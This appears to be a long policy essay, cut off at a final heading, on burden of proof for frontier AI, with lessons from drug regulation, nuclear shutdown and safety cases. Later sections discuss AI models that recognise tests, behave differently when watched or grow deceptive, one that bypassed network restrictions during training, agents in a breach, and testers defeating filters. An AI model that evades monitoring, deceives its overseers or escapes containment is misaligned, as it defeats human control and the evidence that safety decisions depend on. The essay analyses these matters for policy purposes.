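Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market on the grounds that the company had not tested it adequately. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman attributes the outcome to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should count on.

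According to a 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when news of the deformities arrived, and might well have approved it eventually, although people often say the agency had rejected it. European families discovered the danger, and the delay by Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, gave the news time to reach Washington. That evidence would not have existed if every country had waited for evidence from somewhere else.

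Thalidomide still reached Americans because the law let companies supply unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with almost no supervision. Doctors did not have to tell patients that a drug was experimental. Some 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets, and about 20,000 patients took them. Ten babies with deformities were born to women who had taken tablets from American sources in the first three months of pregnancy. A rule that covers only the public release of a frontier model would leave a similar gap for internal deployment and trials with selected customers.

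Congress responded to thalidomide with a 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness and gave the FDA control over clinical testing. But *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) notes that the FDA had kept thalidomide out under the older law, which required only proof of safety. Two drug researchers quoted in the Cato article go further and argue that the 1962 law would not have stopped thalidomide. The episode is therefore good evidence for making companies show that their products are safe before selling them, but much weaker evidence for the particular requirements added in 1962.

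### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency also wanted examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. It invited industry representatives to submit some for its 2001 report, but found none suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched systematically for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the agency's second report, describes the method and results.

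The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from four publications. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure, such as a ban or a warning label, because it suspected a risk, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. High confidence begins at 67% on the scale they borrowed from climate science.

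Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted because it expected a crop disease to return, and the disease did not.
- In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin as a suspected cause of cancer.
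- The FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which can reduce dangerous microbes in food.

The researchers judged about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had harmed high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States. In another third, including the possible link between mobile phones and brain cancer, the science was unsettled. The remaining cases did not qualify for various reasons. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism did not count as a case of regulation because governments never restricted the vaccine over it.

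Another rejected case is that of nitrites, which preserve cured meat. They prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American officials decided against a ban in the late 1970s. They made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction, then monitored bacon plants and helped those that failed. Within a year after monitoring began, the compounds were undetectable in nearly all bacon. Filters and monitored access for Firm A's model would be a similar measure if they worked as well.

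The swine flu programme is the closest of the four false alarms to a decision about frontier AI. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions, and one died. Officials had theories about flu cycles but could not reliably estimate the chance of a pandemic, and they had little time because vaccinating a country takes months. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccine production. Only about 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine, and the programme caused some deaths.

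The swine flu scare of 1976 was a false alarm, but the decision to vaccinate Americans may still have been reasonable. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar financial loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile on financial grounds alone if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2%. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the chance had to be above about 4%. Neither figure includes the harm from the vaccine. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have avoided most of that harm. Some of his colleagues thought distribution would then take too long. If-then commitments have the same problem with lead time.

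### What the count of four leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases does not support so strong a claim. The 88 are cases that critics complained about, not a sample of precautionary measures, so the figure isn't an error rate for precaution. The definition of a false alarm also places the burden of proof on whoever says a regulation was needless. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33.

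Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes the cases that the researchers classified as real risks. He objects that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. In one case, they counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxins was real. He argues that such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

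Both the agency's list and the critics' lists also omit drugs that companies abandoned because testing would cost too much. Patients cannot complain about the loss of a drug that nobody developed. To estimate this loss, researchers have to work out what companies would have produced under a different law.

### New drugs after 1962

Peltzman tried to estimate how much the 1962 drug law reduced the number of new drugs. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a formula not previously sold) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed, and fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962. When he used the model to project what would have happened without the law, it predicted about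 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

He then estimated, in Seidman's summary, that consumers saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman's projection is uncertain because it rests on only 15 yearly observations and because the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In his model, market conditions caused that fall, and the number would have recovered without the law. If it had stayed at 27, the law would account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. A comparison with Britain still supports a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half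 as many in 1966–71.

The estimate of consumers' losses rests on a more doubtful assumption, that doctors stop prescribing drugs that do not work. Peltzman found that demand for new drugs before 1962 was about the same four years after their introduction as at the start, and he inferred that few had been ineffective. But Seidman observes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. Many patients recover anyway, so a useless drug can keep its reputation for years.

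Peltzman's 1973 article also leaves out the law's effects on safety. He addressed them elsewhere by comparing the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major treatments. Seidman calls this calculation "highly speculative". The article is therefore strong evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that it left Americans worse off.

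Recent evidence on faster approval tends to support Peltzman's view. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that lower regulatory barriers for generic drugs brought more competitors and lower prices after 2017, and that consumers gained more than they lost from weaker incentives to innovate. It also finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Both cases favour speed for reasons that may not apply to a new frontier model. Generics copy drugs that have been on sale for years, so doctors already know a good deal about them, and in 2020 people were dying of the disease while they waited for a vaccine.

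### Japan's nuclear shutdown and Europe's chemicals law

After an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months. Power companies burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied whether people died because they could not afford to heat their homes.

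Neidell and colleagues used the fact that regions of Japan had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. Between January 2011 and December 2014, electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Households bought less electricity a month or two after each increase, especially in winter. The researchers then compared deaths at different temperatures and prices in 21 large cities, and found that very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean over 4,500 deaths. A separate projection put deaths from the Fukushima accident's radiation at 130.

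Some of those deaths may have had causes other than the shutdown, since prices rose even in Okinawa. The national figure is also based on the assumption that people in small towns respond like people in big cities. But the study counts only deaths linked to electricity prices and omits any harm from burning more coal, oil and gas.

An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 version does not repeat this comparison. A better comparison is with the deaths the shutdown might have prevented in future accidents, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the shutdown would have had to avert either about 35 accidents in four years, each with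 the same radiation toll, which is hard to believe, or one that was far worse.

A government could also have kept the reactors closed and subsidised winter heating for people who could not afford it. The deaths are evidence against how Japan carried out the shutdown, with little protection from its side effects, but not against every shutdown.

A similar estimate is harder to make for REACH, the EU chemicals law that requires companies to supply safety data. Accountants can add up what companies spend on tests and registration. But many of the cancers the law might prevent would otherwise appear decades later, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened in Europe without it. Counting the substances that companies have withdrawn would not measure the benefit unless researchers also knew whether the substitutes were safer. Whatever its effect on health, REACH has benefited regulators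 by giving them data they would otherwise have lacked.

### Is Europe always more cautious?

Researchers can't simply compare Europe with the United States to see what caution does, because Europe has not been consistently more cautious. According to a common account in The Regulatory Review, American rules were usually stricter from 1960 to 1990, and European rules have been stricter since. But a few famous examples, such as hormones in beef, can make either side look cautious.

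In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues compiled a list of 2,878 risks from the academic literature and drew 100 at random to avoid relying on famous examples. Two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if there was a tie or too little information.

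The average difference in precaution between Europe and the United States over the whole period was close to zero and not statistically significant. Europe became slightly more cautious after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 of the risks and the United States on 14. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso 2014), which summarizes a later book that Hammitt and Wiener helped edit, also describes both sides as applying precaution selectively.

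The scores reflect what the rules say, not how strictly officials enforce them, and they give a trivial risk the same weight as a deadly one. For 12 of the 100 risks, the researchers found no information and recorded a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. The study also does not show which side made better decisions about any particular risk. It still undermines any argument that a general European habit of precaution explains why Europe and America differ in prosperity or in their AI industries.

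### How far the comparison reaches

Frontier AI resembles these industries. A few large companies produce the most capable models and know more about those models than their customers do. Seidman notes that drug companies have little incentive to give doctors full and accurate information when doctors cannot check it. An AI developer describing its safety tests to customers who cannot check them has just as little incentive. Harm can also come long after the decision that allowed it, as it did with asbestos. Someone could misuse a model's weights years after the developer published them.

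The old figures are also a poor guide because frontier models can be replaced quickly. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its approval, so a good trial keeps its value. Before 1962, a new drug took about two years to get from clinical testing to approval. A frontier model may have several successors in that time, so the findings of a slow review would soon be out of date.

A drug regulator can weigh a drug's dangers against its benefits for a particular illness. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Firm A's model might help a cancer researcher, a programmer and a terrorist, so a regulator has no single benefit to weigh against its dangers. Peltzman could use spending on drugs to measure lost benefits, but the losses from blocking a general-purpose model would be spread over many industries. They could be much larger than his method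 would suggest, or very small if other models were nearly as good.

Frontier models lack an accepted safety test, but drug regulation once faced a similar problem. Before 1962, drug companies often submitted evidence that was little better than testimonials, and the law that year introduced the demand for controlled trials. A similar legal requirement might encourage better tests of AI, but it might also greatly increase paperwork. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons would still have to rely on harmless stand-ins.

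Peltzman's results also come from a law that made companies prove their drugs worked. A law aimed at catastrophic risk would not have to require proof that an AI model is useful, which customers can usually judge. Under the older American law, which required proof of safety, companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year. That suggests a safety requirement need not stifle an industry, but the proof required was often weak, and stronger proof would have cost more.

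Frontier AI differs from these cases most in the possible scale of the harm. Every disaster in these studies left survivors who could count the dead and change the rules. Such a record can't show how likely an unsurvivable disaster is, however many cases it contains. It also doesn't show what a society would lose by holding back a technology that might transform medicine, since saccharin labels and corn planting are hardly comparable. The share of past warnings that came true therefore can't replace an estimate of the danger from Firm A's model.

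History is more useful for choosing the form of a restriction. Japan's experience suggests that officials should find out what people will use instead of a restricted technology, and protect those who lose most from the restriction. For Firm A, that favours supervised access for the hospitals and laboratories that most need the model. The thalidomide case suggests that the supervision has to be real, because otherwise a company can distribute a product to thousands of people and call it research.

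## Affirmative safety: what developers would have to show

American drug companies bear the burden of proof and know what to submit, because the law requires controlled trials. A law that put the same burden on frontier AI developers would have to specify what counts as evidence that a model is safe. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues propose that developers present positive evidence that their activities keep each major risk below a threshold set by a regulator. Reporting that they had looked for danger and found none would not be enough.

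The paper's example thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. It doesn't specify whether these are chances per year, per model or per company, which a law would have to settle. Other papers give very different examples. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% over the period for which a system is approved, and Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts put Firm A's risk at 0.1% to 5%, which is 100 to 5,000 times the first paper's limit for biological weapons.

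Wasil and colleagues want developers to provide technical and organisational evidence. The technical evidence covers how the model behaves, how it works internally, and how the developer trained it. Behaviour alone can mislead, because two models can give identical answers even if one follows instructions only when it infers that someone is watching. The paper therefore suggests testing the developer's tools. Testers would take perhaps 100 models, train an undisclosed number to deceive, and see whether the developer could identify those models on inputs where all 100 answer alike. In 2024, research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

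The organisational evidence covers protection of model weights against theft, emergency plans, and safety culture. Nuclear inspectors already assess safety culture through site visits, interviews and a plant's record of decisions. Organisational evidence shows whether a company is likely to notice and correct its mistakes, but it is little help in judging whether a particular model is dangerous, because a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

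### How a safety case works

A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument. Companies in industries such as energy and transport used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow the rules without examining how its own system might fail. A safety case requires the company to examine those possible failures itself and defend its conclusions.

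Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into a claim about the level of risk, an argument for the claim, evidence for each step of the argument, and the conditions under which the case holds. Good test results alone are not a safety case, because the reader still has to work out why they are good enough. The conditions matter because models change after release. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and must write a new case once the model's abilities exceed that margin.

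Clymer and colleagues describe six steps for building a safety case. The developer defines the whole system it wants to deploy, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as the security of the weights. It then divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part alone, and estimates the risk from the parts acting together. A developer that skipped the last step could have missed the risk of the Hugging Face breach, in which several hundred agents took part.

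They also distinguish four types of argument, using the comparison of a robber and a diamond:

- *Inability*: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, as an infant could not steal the diamond.
- *Control*: the system could not cause a catastrophe under the restrictions placed on it, as a robber in jail could not reach the diamond.
- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, as an honest person would leave the diamond alone.
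- *Deference*: a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe, as the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond.

Inability arguments are the easiest to make today, but they stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on control next, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference.

### A short case for Firm A

Firm A's safety case might look like this:

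| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offering the model to the public for 12 months carries less than a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophic biological attack. |
| Conditions | Customers use the model through an interface, the filters stay on, and the weights stay secure. |
| Argument | A catastrophe requires that the model can give novices real help, that someone gets this help past the filters, and that the help leads to a successful attack. Together, these are unlikely enough. |
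| Evidence | An uplift study for the first step, attempts by hired testers to defeat the filters for the second, and expert judgment for the third. |

The most pessimistic expert's 5% might come from multiplying a 50% chance that the model can give real help by a 10% chance that such help would lead to a catastrophe within the year without filters. Suppose the uplift study finds no real help. If such studies miss real help 20% of the time and correctly clear 95% of models that give none, the expert's 50% should fall to about 17%, and the overall risk to about 1.7%. To bring that risk below 1%, the chance that someone gets past the filters during the year must be no more than about 57%.

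The second step is the weakest part of the case. The third step rests on thinner evidence, but the calculation already uses the pessimist's figure for it. The safeguards in the second step have to hold for a whole year against everyone who tries to defeat them, while Firm A's testers may have had only a few weeks. Clymer and colleagues warn that users collectively put far more effort into defeating safeguards than evaluators do. If one person publishes a method that works, the chance of failure approaches 100% and the risk returns to 1.7%. The people who get past the filters may also be more skilled than the novices in the study, and so better able to use what they learn.

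Firm A could repair the link by adding a condition that it will close any gap within days or withdraw the model, a promise it can make only because it has kept the weights.

A company writing its own safety case may not look very hard for weaknesses in it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators read both the developer's safety case and a risk case written by independent experts, as if the system were on trial.

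### Why testing alone cannot supply the proof

Firm A might hope to avoid all this argument by running a very large number of tests. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

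(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million trials in total to reach one in a million.

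Even a one-in-a-million failure rate may be too high, because people will use the model many times. If there are 10,000 dangerous requests in a year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. Showing by tests alone that the chance of any failure in *N* uses is below 1% takes about 300 × *N* clean trials, so Firm A would need about 3 million for those 10,000 requests. If only one failure in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, about 3,000 trials would be enough to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. But Firm A would need evidence other than the tests for the one-in-1,000 figure.

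Nuclear engineers face a similar statistical problem. Wasil and colleagues cite an American requirement that reactor designs show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Demonstrating this from operating experience would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, so engineers instead calculate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they can test separately. Firm A cannot do the same because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

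The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of AI models usually are not. If a filter misses one wording of a request, it will probably miss similar wordings too. Three million prompts that consist of 3,000 ideas, each reworded 1,000 times, may be equivalent to only 3,000 independent trials. The bound is then 0.1%, a thousand times weaker than three million independent trials would give.

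The trials must also be representative of real use. Attackers search for requests that work, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against them. Clymer and colleagues also worry about "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur among millions of users. For biological weapons, even a perfect record on harmless stand-in tasks does not show how well those tasks match the real one.

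If a model can recognise tests, a clean record may show only how it behaves when tested. Suppose it recognised 90% of three million tests. The other 300,000 would support a bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 100,000, and testers would first have to identify them, even though the model might not mention in its written reasoning that it had recognised a test. If it recognised all of them, further trials of the same kind would provide no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

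Test recognition weakens trustworthiness arguments most, because they depend on the model behaving the same way when nobody is checking. For inability arguments, developers can partly address the problem by training the model on examples of people performing the harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. If the model still fails afterwards, it probably lacks the ability and was not just hiding it. But Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when this method works. Firm A's filters are less affected by test recognition if they are separate programs that inspect the model's answers.

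### How much confidence can a safety case carry?

A developer can estimate a tiny risk in a safety case and still have made a mistake. Let *f* be the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and *s* the risk from the model if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then at least *f* × *s*, whatever the developer's estimate. If *s* is 5%, meeting a threshold of 1 in 100,000 requires *f* to be below 1 in 5,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a regulator would need a record of about 15,000 comparable safety cases, all of them sound, to be confident of that. For a threshold of 1%, *f* can be as high as 20%, which a careful review might plausibly achieve.

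Experience in other industries doesn't provide a figure for *f*. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because serious accidents are too rare for a good comparison. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, while critics say they give a false sense of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI and still calls the debate about them "nascent". *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, favours the approach but lists open questions about the method.

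Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of its quick tests for biological risk. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough for a strong argument that it is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A safety case written under these conditions could support a moderate claim like Firm A's 1%, but hardly one of 1 in 100,000.

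### Evidence before training and before release

A developer that must make its case before training has much less to offer, as the table shows.

| Question | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Forecasts from smaller and earlier models | Tests of the model itself, including uplift studies |
| Does it behave as intended? | Results from earlier models, which may not carry over | Tests, and records of its use inside the company |
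| Do the filters work? | Only trials on other models | Direct attempts to defeat them |
| Could anyone steal it, or could it escape? | Attacks on the company's own security and test environments | The same, with the finished model among the attackers |

Only the last row offers much direct evidence before training, so a case at that stage must be mainly a control argument, which holds that the company can contain whatever the training produces. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar division. During training, when the company knows less about whether a model will behave as intended, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, its own behaviour matters more. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment, but a new model may be stronger than any of them. The company also concludes from the Hugging Face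 breach that it should not rely on isolation alone.

Training has several stages, however, and the evidence improves between them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards good results, starts from a model that already exists. A developer can test that model, run a smaller version of the training, and test it again. OpenAI did this in August 2026, saying it would hold its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It is therefore more reasonable to require developers to make a new case at each stage than to require them to prove everything before training begins. For the first stage, a regulator could ask for secure storage and a credible forecast.

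Forecasting when a model will cross a capability threshold requires a measure of capability that works across companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross such a threshold. OpenAI's leaders would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, and the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

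### Burdens that companies set for themselves

OpenAI had already adopted a version of the idea for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

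The documentation covers how the company contains and monitors the model and trains it to behave. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition at which work must stop. This addresses one of the main weaknesses in the evidence. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal deployment or public release.

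Under OpenAI's approval procedure, as Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause the affected training. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money and time when they use it.

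OpenAI has accepted some of those losses. Its September pause, which began after a model in training bypassed the company's network restrictions, lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had become more deceptive about its own actions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI had found a problem in both cases, so a company that didn't have to prove safety might have done the same. The August hold is better evidence of a reversed burden, because OpenAI was waiting for signs that the training was safe.

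Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an older test of whether companies keep to such burdens. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that replaced it in February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds public, nonbinding safety goals and reports every three to six months on the risk from Anthropic's models. Outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances, but this requirement did not yet apply to the models Anthropic had at the time.

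Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the later requirements alone. The highest standard of security for model weights, for example, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND study that Anthropic quotes, and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

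Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a broken promise and that some conclude voluntary commitments are worthless. The employee who led the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed revisions and had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that people easily got the impression of a firmer promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

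The reply is a fair reading of the text, but accepting it means conceding the main point about self-imposed burdens. Anthropic kept the duty to argue its case in public but loosened the consequences if that argument fails, before reaching the levels where failure would have mattered most. By July 2026, it had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes quickly, but a developer that can rewrite the test at any time does not really bear a burden of proof.

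Such commitments have some value, although critics call them worthless. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that other companies adopted similar frameworks within months. Later in 2026 it delayed training new models by six weeks. Companies have shown that they will accept a few weeks' delay and pay for safeguards they can afford, but none has yet shown that it would stop indefinitely, on its own, because it could not prove its next model was safe.

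### The objection that nobody can meet the burden

A rule that imposes a burden of proof nobody can meet is a ban, and there is good evidence that developers could face one. Clymer and colleagues examine sixteen arguments for safety, and none gets full marks on all three of their criteria: being usable soon, providing strong evidence and applying to very powerful systems. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. Under a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a regulator would have to refuse Firm A even after a successful uplift study. The rule would then stop the industry, even if legislators had intended only a safety test.

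One reply is to grade the standard by the severity of the harm. Aviation authorities rate risks on five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and tolerate minor problems far more often than catastrophic ones. If a regulator sets the approval threshold by weighing how bad each of the two possible errors would be, Firm A might need to show only that its risk is below 1%, which is achievable. But grading makes the burden heavier for the worst outcomes, so it does not help a developer whose system might escape human control. A regulator also shouldn't relax a threshold merely because companies cannot meet it. Anthropic considered defining its highest levels of safeguards so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

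Another reply is to approve limited uses. The number of clean trials needed is proportional to the number of dangerous attempts, so if vetting customers cut those attempts from 10,000 a year to 100, Firm A would need 30,000 trials instead of three million. The firm could offer the model to selected hospitals and laboratories first and make the case for wider release later. This works only if the vetting is reliable and the weights are secure. In the meantime, the public loses some of the benefits of a general-purpose model. Limited approval also doesn't help a developer that wants to publish its weights.

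Some supporters would accept a ban if no developer could show that its system is acceptably safe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in voluntary guidance that developers stop developing and deploying a system that poses catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with this principle and want a regulator to apply it. On this view, if no developer can meet the standard, the fault lies with the technology, not the rule, and developers have a strong reason to invest in better evidence.

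Some of the evidence developers would need comes only from building and studying more capable models. A ban on all training would therefore slow the research needed to justify lifting it. The regulator would have to allow contained experiments and say in advance what results would be enough to end the ban.

Firm A faces a demanding burden, but a graded standard and limited access make it possible to meet. Clymer and colleagues expect that trustworthiness arguments for a system that could evade human control will need fundamental research advances. A legislature that limits the risk of losing control to 1 in 100,000 is therefore choosing to stop such systems until those advances arrive, and it should defend the law on that basis.

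## Licensing, pre-approval and conditional bans

A developer's burden of proof has little effect unless a law specifies when the developer must present its evidence, who judges it, and what the developer may do in the meantime. The most direct arrangement is pre-approval, under which an activity may not begin until an authority permits it, for example by granting a licence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this kind of regulation as required testing combined with a veto over what the company does next. The two powers strengthen each other, because a company tests more thoroughly when a poor result can lead the regulator to refuse permission, and it has a reason to behave well towards a regulator that will also judge its next product.

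Fines alone give a weaker incentive than a permit requirement. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that rich technology companies often treat fines as an item in the yearly budget. If releasing a model three months early is worth $500 million to a company and the penalty is $1 million a day, the company pays about $90 million and still gains about $410 million. When sales are unlawful without a permit, a court can order the company to stop selling, and customers can check whether the permit exists.

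### What the law has to specify

Legislators must first decide whether to license the company, the training run or the release. A company licence resembles a bank's licence, in that it depends on security, staff and procedures and requires no judgment about any particular model. A licence for a training run or a release concerns a single model, and regulators have much better evidence about that model by the time of release.

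Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, consider a licence for wide deployment and possibly another for development. Their reasons for regulating before release include theft, internal use and the possibility that some models may never reach the public. Licensing at this stage has precedents. American experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass a security assessment and admit inspectors. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest activities, and only where other rules seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of the time might be excessive.

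The duty to apply also needs a trigger that works before anyone has tested the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for an American licensing agency, would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Developers can calculate this figure in advance, and training on that scale costs too much to hide easily. But the same ability takes less computation every year. A model with 7 billion parameters, released in late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model just over the threshold today could be built two years later with about a ninth of the computation, and without a licence. Lowering the threshold would cover that model but also more companies. *Certified Safe* would let officials include smaller training runs with unusual designs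 or expected abilities.

Another difficulty is deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. A drug is a particular molecule, but developers and their customers can alter a model through further training or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. *Guardrails for Growth*, published by a British Commons committee in November 2026, would require a new assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use, according to SCL. That is sensible if "material" is defined. Otherwise, every small update might need its own review.

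*Certified Safe* models its safety standard on aviation, where the regulator and the manufacturer of a new aircraft agree on a list of testable requirements. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions because of its novel features. Nobody can yet write such a list for the danger that a model will help with biological weapons, so the first licences would have to rely on a safety case and expert judgment.

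### Deadlines, silence and appeals

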